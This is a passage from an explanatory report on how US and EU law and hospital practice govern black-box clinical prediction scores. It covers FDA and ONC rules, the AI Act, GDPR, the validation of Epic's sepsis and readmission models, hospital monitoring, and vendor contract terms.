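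The third criterion raises two problems. Readmission is an event, not a disease or condition. A score is also a single output, whereas the FDA's usual examples are lists of options. In January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this *enforcement discretion*, the software may still legally be a device, and the FDA could change its policy without a new law.

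Two of the FDA's examples of this policy are risk scores. One predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The other estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA would still regulate the first as a device if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. It would also regulate as a device any software that used near real-time measurements to predict death in the hospital and guide immediate escalation of care.

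A 30-day readmission score used to plan phone calls looks more like the two examples the FDA does not regulate, while Kaiser's hourly alert, which predicts deterioration within 12 hours, looks more like the ones it does. A discharge team usually has at least a few hours to read a chart, but a score that first appears as the patient is leaving allows little time for independent review.

Some developers may not need this exemption, because another part of the 2016 law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including population health management and the use of past claims to predict future use of care. A score that only helps allocate case managers' time might fit that description, and this exclusion does not require independent review. Software that also recommended stopping a drug would be much harder to call administrative. Two products could therefore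 run the same model but have different legal duties because their developers intended them for different uses.

The FDA treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, so an app that showed patients their readmission risk and advised them what to do would not qualify for the exemption for software meant for clinicians.

### The 31 source attributes

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC can therefore influence most hospitals' software without regulating the hospitals.

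Its 2024 rule covered tools that learn relationships from training data and produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) points out that this definition applied regardless of a tool's risk or purpose. It included ordinary regressions, so developers could not avoid the rule by choosing a simple model.

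From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about it, called *source attributes*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) names readmission scores among the tools covered. It says the attributes included who built and paid for the tool, as well as its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation and maintenance. Developers also had to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

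The attributes describe the model and give no reason for any patient's score, but they can reveal faults that a reason would not. A busy doctor could easily accept the attribution "distance from hospital: −6". But if the developers disclosed on a label that they had counted only returns to the same hospital, a committee would see that readmissions to other hospitals were missing.

### Why the government removed them

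ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule published on October 28, removes the source attributes and the risk-management requirement. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and a few provisions follow on January 1, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The old requirements are therefore still formally in force in early December.

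The rule drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven others, including the one on decision support (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC had proposed dropping 34 criteria. It gave up many of those cuts but kept its plan to remove the source attributes.

ONC gave its reasons in the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register in December 2025. Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes during care. ONC had found "no publicly available evidence indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute. It also found no evidence that the requirement had led hospitals to drop a poor algorithm or test one on their own patients.

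ONC had expected large benefits from the 2024 rule. For sepsis alone, it had estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years, because hospitals with better information would choose more sensitive models. It now concluded that these benefits were not appearing. It also agreed with developers that certified products faced requirements that competing health AI products did not. ONC believed that removing the requirements would reduce costs, encourage innovation and comply with a January 2025 executive order on AI.

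The lack of evidence means less than it seems to. The attributes had been available for only about a year when ONC published the proposal. A hospital committee that reads a label and decides against a product also has no reason to announce it. The evidence about clinicians came from the companies that had to produce the labels. Still, ONC is probably right that few doctors read the labels on the ward, and supporters of the requirement had no published study showing that it improved care.

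A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some commenters argued that the attributes' main readers were the people who buy and oversee hospital software, not clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the attributes to a nutrition label and argued that they could reveal a tool's potential for bias, for example through facts about its training data. TechTarget reports that WEDI, a health technology industry group, also opposed the changes to the decision-support requirements. NRHA, which represents rural health providers, said it had supported the 2024 rule partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent.

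The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) proposed keeping the attributes but making them machine-readable. Hospitals, insurers and accreditors could then check them continuously as developers updated their models. This would answer the complaint that clinicians don't read labels, but not the complaint about cost.

ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but went ahead with the repeal. According to Nonalgorithmic, it also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Many readmission scores may fall outside FDA regulation, which would leave only the nondiscrimination rule. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, but small hospitals may have little bargaining power.

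### Discrimination and notice to patients

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every US hospital. A 2024 regulation applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether automated or on paper, so it can cover a LACE table as well as a neural network.

Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the hospital's size and resources, and on what the developer has told it.

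A hospital that uses Epic's readmission model would have to consider it under the regulation, because age is one of the model's inputs. LACE does not use age, sex or race, but its comorbidity count includes dementia, which can be a disability. For either tool, the regulation does not require a reason for a patient's score or a full description of the model. But the hospital needs to know the inputs, and the source attributes had to disclose any use of several of these traits. The repeal therefore makes it harder for hospitals to get the information they need to meet this duty, which still applies.

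Checking a model's inputs for protected traits would also miss many unfair models. The care-management score that Obermeyer and colleagues audited included age but not race. A hospital would have had to review the score because it used age, but a review limited to age would not have shown that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The general ban on discrimination applies regardless of a model's inputs.

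State laws mostly require notice. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations based on a patient's record, to review the results and tell their patients about the AI. This requirement probably covers a readmission score only if the score comes with advice about treatment. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, more broadly requires providers to disclose the use of AI in health services or treatment. Since 2025, California has required a disclaimer on messages that generative AI writes about patients' clinical information, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them. A patient in either state might learn that software was involved without learning why the score was high.

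### Which scores the EU calls high-risk

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. A readmission model can enter that category in two ways.

A readmission-risk score may be a medical device under EU law, which covers software intended to predict a disease or its course, among other medical purposes. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it usually belongs to a class that an independent body must assess before sale. The AI Act treats AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. As in the United States, a score that only helps a manager plan staffing might not be a medical device, depending largely on the developer's stated purpose.

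Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk uses. These include systems for triaging emergency patients, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. A public hospital that offered follow-up care only to patients above a cutoff might come under the second category, but it could argue that the score sets priorities among people who are all eligible. Developers can sometimes show that a listed system poses too little risk to count as high-risk, unless the system profiles people. Estimating a named patient's risk of returning to hospital is very likely profiling.

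Article 13 requires any high-risk system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. If the system can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must also describe that capability. The article does not clearly require a reason for each score, so a black-box model with good documentation could probably comply.

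Article 14 requires developers to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 comes closest to a right to reasons. If a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. Patients have no such right if a readmission model is high-risk only because it is a medical device, although the model may affect their treatment more directly than a listed system would.

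Most of this is not yet in force. The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026 for listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. Amendments proposed in November 2025 moved those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Article 86 was not postponed, but it depends on the high-risk classification, which was postponed, so it probably has little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market when the requirements begin are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

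### Automated decisions under EU data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and applies regardless of how the AI Act classifies a risk score. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, the hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Under Article 15, the patient can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

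The Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested that she might not be able to pay. She asked how the credit agency had reached that result.

The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "without frequent admissions, the score would be 13%".

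The agency could not refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interests against the customer's. A developer that kept its readmission model secret would face the same procedure if a hospital used the model for decisions covered by Article 22.

Most hospitals probably don't make solely automated decisions with risk scores. If a doctor and a case manager discuss each red score, as Duke expected its staff to do, the decision is not solely automated. A program like Kaiser's would come closer to being solely automated, because it enrolls patients above 25% automatically, and someone at 24% may miss the extra calls without anyone considering the case. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a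 lender relies heavily on it. A hospital whose staff approve every recommendation without reviewing it would therefore have a weak defense.

The patient scored at 24% would also have to show that missing a series of phone calls affected them as significantly as a legal decision would. The Court has not ruled on a comparable case. Even if Article 22 does not apply, patients can usually obtain the score itself, because it is their personal data.

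This gives hospitals an odd incentive to replace strict protocols with staff discretion, since doing so may free them from having to give patients reasons, even if the staff nearly always agree with the score. A European hospital that copied Kaiser's program would have to decide whether to add a human review mainly for legal reasons.

### What the rules assume about explanations

Each of these rules assumes that information will change what somebody does, but few require evidence that it will.

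| Rule | Information required | Who should be able to use it | Required test of whether they can |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption, fourth criterion | Description of the model, with some facts about the patient | The clinician | Usability testing "in some cases" |
| Source attributes, until December 28, 2026 | Description of the model | Users of the record software | None |
| Section 1557 | Neither; the hospital must look for certain inputs | The hospital | None |
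| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Description of the model, with help interpreting its output | The hospital and its overseers | No set test of whether overseers catch errors |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Reason for a decision | The patient | None |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Reason for a solely automated decision | The patient | None in advance; a court can review the explanation |

The FDA's criterion depends most on an untested assumption. It treats a clinician who can review the basis for a recommendation as someone who will not rely primarily on it. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps let clinicians review what a biased model was responding to, but most of the loss in accuracy remained. (That software would not have qualified for the exemption, because it analyzed images.)

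The statute concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a developer can satisfy it even if no clinician ever reads the description. In the same year, ONC, which belongs to the same department as the FDA, abolished its requirement for a very similar description, arguing that clinicians had neither the time nor the background to use it. If ONC is right about clinicians, the FDA's exemption rests partly on a document that hardly anyone reads during care.

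A developer could test this before claiming the exemption by giving discharge nurses the software and its labeling with some planted errors. The FDA's advice on usability testing allows such a study but does not require one.

The European right to an explanation is instead meant to help people contest decisions. The phone customer could check whether the agency had her income right. A patient with a low readmission score could notice that the record omits a stay at another hospital. But few patients would know to ask, since those who never get a follow-up call are unlikely to learn that a score was the reason.

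## What hospitals check before and after they use a black-box score

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest federal figures. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals had a predictive model working inside their electronic health record system, up from 66% the year before. Of these hospitals, 80% had a model from the company that supplies their record system, 52% had one from another company and 50% had built their own. About nine in ten used models to predict inpatients' risks, though the figures don't count readmission scores separately.

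The table shows how many of the hospitals with models had checked them.

| Check | At least some models | All or most models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

These figures probably overstate how much hospitals check, because the hospitals were reporting on themselves. Only about half of those invited replied, and the answers don't show how thorough a check had to be to count. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives lower figures from a study of 2023 data, in which 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated bias. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them, according to MedTech Dive. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to do so.

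### The Epic Sepsis Model

A hospital that skips its own tests has to rely on the vendor's figures, and Epic's sepsis alert shows the danger. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic released the model behind the alert in 2018 and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. With a cutoff of 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 1,000 patients, 66 of whom had sepsis, the model would have flagged about 180, including 22 with sepsis, and missed the other 44 sepsis cases. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel,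 Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes these results in its review of 22 independent studies.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the tuning hospitals need to do before using the model. It also said the researchers' cutoff was low and would suit a rapid-response team that wanted to check many patients, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher cutoff would have reduced the false alarms but missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them.

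Epic and the researchers had also defined sepsis differently. One researcher said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise (Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). A vendor's AUC can therefore be correct but not apply to the outcome a hospital cares about.

The model also had a spurious predictor: antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients, which found that some information reached the model only after clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis. An accuracy test that includes scores from after that point credits the model with the doctors' own judgment. This version was a regression, so anyone who could see its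 weights could have noticed that it used antibiotics as an input.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses boosted trees trained on each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 stays at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new version is harder to interpret but performed better at every site, although local training and a better definition of sepsis may explain much of the improvement.

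False alarms remained common. At cutoffs that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The AUC also excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the new model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without one. At Michigan, these patients accounted for 30% of all sepsis cases.

### Independent tests of Epic's readmission model

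Patel and colleagues found five independent studies of the first version of Epic's readmission model, the one Duke used.

| Patients | Number | Readmitted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Raleigh Hospital | 17,785 | 10.7% | 0.76 |
| Duke Regional Hospital | 27,405 | 10.0% | 0.72 |
| Duke University Hospital | 67,219 | 12.4% | 0.72 |
| Denver Health | 8,314 | 6.9% | 0.71 |
| Lucerne, Switzerland | 23,116 | 5.1% | 0.69 |
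| University of Pennsylvania, cancer patients | 1,289 | 9.6% | 0.69 |
| Duke, patients sent home on intravenous antibiotics | 467 | 20.1% | 0.51 |

The combined AUC was 0.70 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.73), slightly below the 0.73 that Epic reported from one site. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, a hospital with 1,000 discharges, 90 readmissions and time for 100 calls would find about 24 of the returning patients at an AUC of 0.70 and 27 at 0.73. The differences between groups of patients matter more, because at an AUC of 0.51 using the score is little better than choosing whom to call at random.

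More than three-quarters of the patients in these studies came from Duke, so we can infer little from the combined figure about a rural hospital in another state. Most studies in the review also didn't report calibration.

Epic responded that the review mostly covered its first-generation models and that hospitals can adapt some of the current ones to their own patients (TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*). It also said it already advises customers to validate models locally. Patel and colleagues knew of only one published outside test of any second-version model, a sepsis model. A hospital considering a newer readmission model may therefore have to test the model itself.

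### Checks before staff see a score

The first step is to write down what staff will do with the score. A specific statement, such as "A case manager phones everyone above the cutoff within two days," lets the hospital work out which patients to test the model on, when the score has to be ready and what the consequences of a mistake would be. "Supports discharge planning" is too vague to test. A phone call is a good first use because it is inexpensive and rarely hurts anyone. Staff may still use the score in other ways. For example, a doctor who sees a low-risk score may send a patient home a day early, and the hospital will find out only if somebody checks how staff are using the score.

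*Local validation* means testing the model on the hospital's own patients, usually by scoring last year's discharges and checking who returned. It can reveal that a model that works elsewhere fails at this hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. Epic's first sepsis model had AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across those hospitals, and it did worst at the two with the most sepsis.

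The hospital also has to test the score that staff will act on. Epic's readmission score changes every four hours, so testing each patient's highest score could produce a different result from testing the score on the morning of discharge. In the 2026 sepsis study, the new model's AUC at Michigan was 0.82 for whole stays, but 0.75 for predicting sepsis within four hours from each score.

A model can look more accurate on old records than it will be in use, because those records contain information that arrived late. A diagnosis code that a clerk entered a week after discharge is in last year's data but won't be there when the case manager needs the score. A silent trial catches this because the model has only the data available at the time. It also measures accuracy before anyone's response to the score can change the outcomes. Patel and colleagues consider it the minimum before a hospital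 uses one of these models.

A silent trial needs enough patients. Suppose a hospital plans to flag a tenth of discharges and expects a quarter of those patients to return. To estimate that share to within 5 percentage points, it needs about

1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.05² = 288 flagged patients

or 2,880 discharges. A hospital with 1,000 discharges a month could finish in about four months, including the 30 days needed to see who returns. One with 100 a month would need almost two and a half years. Small hospitals may have to combine their results with those of similar hospitals, which weakens the test as a check on local conditions.

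Neither test shows how staff will respond to the score. A model whose predictions reflect the effects of treatment, as the asthma rule did, can also pass both tests.

The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study could not test both versions silently because they already relied on sepsis alerts. They switched the alerts to the new version and ran the old one in the background. Using live alerts made the results harder to interpret, because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders, which would make the alert appear correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

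The hospital should also check calibration, overall and for particular groups. Wong and colleagues tested the new sepsis model by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But checking those categories would not have revealed the readmission model's failure for Duke patients on intravenous antibiotics. There were only 467 of these patients, too few to affect the overall AUC noticeably, so someone had to think of checking them separately. Clinicians can help by naming the patients whose care after discharge is unusual. A subgroup check can still miss a bias in the recorded outcome, like the one in the care-management score.

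Last, the hospital has to set a cutoff, and one copied from another hospital can work very badly. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a cutoff of 14 on the new model and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. For follow-up calls, it's sensible to start from the number of patients staff can help, which is how Duke arrived at 21. This keeps the list short enough to finish, but it doesn't show whether patients just below the cutoff need help. If a case manager leaves and the hospital raises the cutoff, some patients lose their calls even though their risk hasn't changed.

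Epic's replies to its critics show that no cutoff solves every problem. In 2021 it said the Michigan researchers' cutoff was low. After a later study found that the alerts came too late, it said that study's cutoff was higher than most of its customers used (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*). The two replies are consistent, because a lower cutoff gives earlier alerts but more false ones.

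### Checks after launch

Once staff see the score, they need to be able to override it, by skipping a patient with a red score or calling one with a green score. Overrides let staff use information the model doesn't have. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026), written by an industry body for hospitals that buy AI, recommends tracking how often and in what patterns users override a tool. If staff on one ward override half of its red scores, the model may be wrong about that ward's patients.

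A low override rate is harder to interpret, because staff may agree with the scores or may have stopped checking them. Staff also seldom have a reason to open the chart of a patient with a green (low-risk) score. A hospital could have a nurse review a small random sample of those charts each month without seeing the scores, then compare the nurse's judgments with the scores.

*Drift* is a loss of accuracy over time as patients, treatment or record-keeping change. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to monitor a model's inputs as well as its results, and to decide in advance how much change will trigger a new validation. Monitoring the inputs gives earlier warning. If a laboratory renames its sodium test and the model stops receiving sodium values, a daily count of missing values would show the problem the next morning, while readmission data would take at least a month.

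Readmission data are also noisy. If a hospital flags 400 patients a month and expects 25% to return, the number who return will usually vary between about 83 and 117 by chance alone. A fall in the true rate from 25% to 22% would probably go unnoticed in any one month. A larger fall could mean that the model has become less accurate or that the calls are working. Monitoring for change also won't reveal a fault that was there from the start.

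Hospitals also need a rule for switching a model off. It should name who decides, what result triggers the decision and what staff will do without the score. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive models had more than one body accountable for evaluating them, and a quarter had four. Having several bodies brings in more expertise, but each may expect another to act. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance* describes a committee that can retire an underperforming tool even if the department using it objects.

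By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the sepsis model, according to Epic. More than 100 organizations still used the original, four years after the Michigan results. Some may have kept it because it worked well locally, others because they had no procedure for replacing it. Switching off a readmission score is easier if staff have a fallback, such as LACE.

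### When a wrong score can hurt the patient

All these checks assume that the hospital uses the score for the purpose it tested. A score that is good enough for choosing whom to phone may be unacceptable for deciding who stays in hospital. Patel and colleagues recommend choosing cutoffs by *net benefit*, which counts the patients a score correctly flags and subtracts a penalty for those it flags needlessly. Per 1,000 patients,

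net benefit = correct flags − needless flags × p / (1 − p)

where p is the lowest risk at which the action would be worth taking. Suppose a hospital flags 100 of every 1,000 patients and 25 of them will return. If staff would make nine needless calls to reach one returning patient, p is 10% and the net benefit of calling them is 25 − 75 × 1/9, or about 17.

Now suppose the hospital uses the same list to delay discharge by two days. The longer stay exposes patients to infections, makes frail people weaker, and occupies a bed that someone else may need. If the hospital considers one needless delay as bad as failing to keep one patient who will return, p is 50% and the net benefit is 25 − 75 = −50. Acting on the predictions now does more harm than good, even though they are as accurate as before.

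The table sets out what a hospital should have in place for each use.

| Use of the score | Effect of a wrong score | What should be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a follow-up call | An unneeded call, or usual care without one | The checks above; no reason needed for each score |
| Delaying discharge | Unneeded days in hospital | Evidence that a longer stay helps such patients; a doctor's own assessment; reasons that the doctor and patient can check |
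| Refusing a rehabilitation place | Loss of treatment that might have restored independence | Evidence about who benefits from rehabilitation; written criteria; human review of every refusal; a way to appeal |
| Rationing another scarce service | Someone with greater need goes without | A rule that people can read in advance; a comparison of scores with need across groups; a way to consider patients with low scores |

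Patients have a stronger case for being given a reason in the last three rows because they have something to contest. Suppose a hospital refuses an 80-year-old man with a broken hip a rehabilitation place because his predicted readmission risk is 45%. His family has no way to contest that number. If the hospital explains that he had three hospital stays last spring, they can reply that two were for planned operations.

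Even a correct reason wouldn't justify using the score this way without evidence about rehabilitation, because a man with a high risk of readmission may be the one who would gain most from a place. Adding attributions to a black box is also a weak safeguard, since they haven't reliably helped clinicians recognize wrong advice. A hospital would do better to base these decisions on written clinical criteria, or on a short score that the family's own doctor could recalculate.

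Human review can change many decisions if it covers every refusal. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and the vendors earn part of their pay from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by clinical staff raised the approval rate to 84%, according to Nonalgorithmic. So of every 100 requests, the AI didn't approve 38, and staff then approved 22 of those. Some of the 38 may have gone to staff only because the software was uncertain, so they weren't necessarily all errors. But if staff had reviewed only the refusals that patients appealed, many of the 22 would probably not have been approved.

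### Professional guidance and certification

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, issued guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It has seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety reporting, bias assessment and training. The guidance advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether they will tune or validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. It also advises hospitals to monitor a tool more often the closer it is to decisions about care.

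The guidance calls the black-box problem a challenge for understanding and trust, but none of its seven elements requires a reason for an individual result. The transparency element is mainly about telling patients when AI affects their care. The guidance therefore works well for a hospital that uses a score to offer follow-up calls, but gives little help to one that wants to use a score to refuse someone a service.

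In 2026, CHAI then published detailed playbooks that cover hospitals' own policies and how they manage outside suppliers. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). In July, the New Jersey health system Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced that it was the first to be certified. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out that the certification assesses how an organization governs AI and doesn't evaluate individual products. A certified hospital could therefore still use a readmission score that works badly for some of its patients.

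Joint Commission and CHAI also ask hospitals to report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organization. According to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026), the patient-safety organization ECRI began accepting reports of AI errors from health care providers in August 2026. Pooled reports could reveal a fault that is too rare for one hospital to notice. They will work less well for readmission scores, because when a patient never gets a call, it seldom looks like an error.

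### What a contract can require

Now that the federal duty to disclose source attributes is ending, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the ones they need into the purchase agreement and ask for them again with every model update. For a readmission score, the most useful are probably the validation results and the outcome the developer trained the model to predict, including how the developer counted deaths, planned stays and returns to other hospitals.

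The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests further terms that would support the checks described above:

- The vendor agrees to accuracy thresholds and must tell the hospital if performance declines.
- The hospital gets advance notice of updates, such as 30 days for routine ones, and can try them in a test system first.
- The hospital can delay or reject an update, and the vendor helps it return to an earlier version if an update causes problems.
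- The vendor discloses changes to the model's design or training data.
- For high-risk uses, the hospital gets access to the rationale for the model's decisions.

Like the table of uses, the last term requires reasons where mistakes can do serious harm. "Rationale" needs a definition, because a vendor could otherwise satisfy the term with an incomplete list of attributions. A hospital could instead ask for enough access to change one input at a time and rerun the score, so that its own analysts could test any explanation the vendor supplies.

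One term the council suggests, keeping test results and performance metrics confidential, could work against hospitals. A hospital that agreed to it without an exception might be unable to publish a study like Michigan's, or to warn another hospital that a score fails for patients on intravenous antibiotics. The contract should explicitly allow the hospital to publish its own test results and report safety problems.
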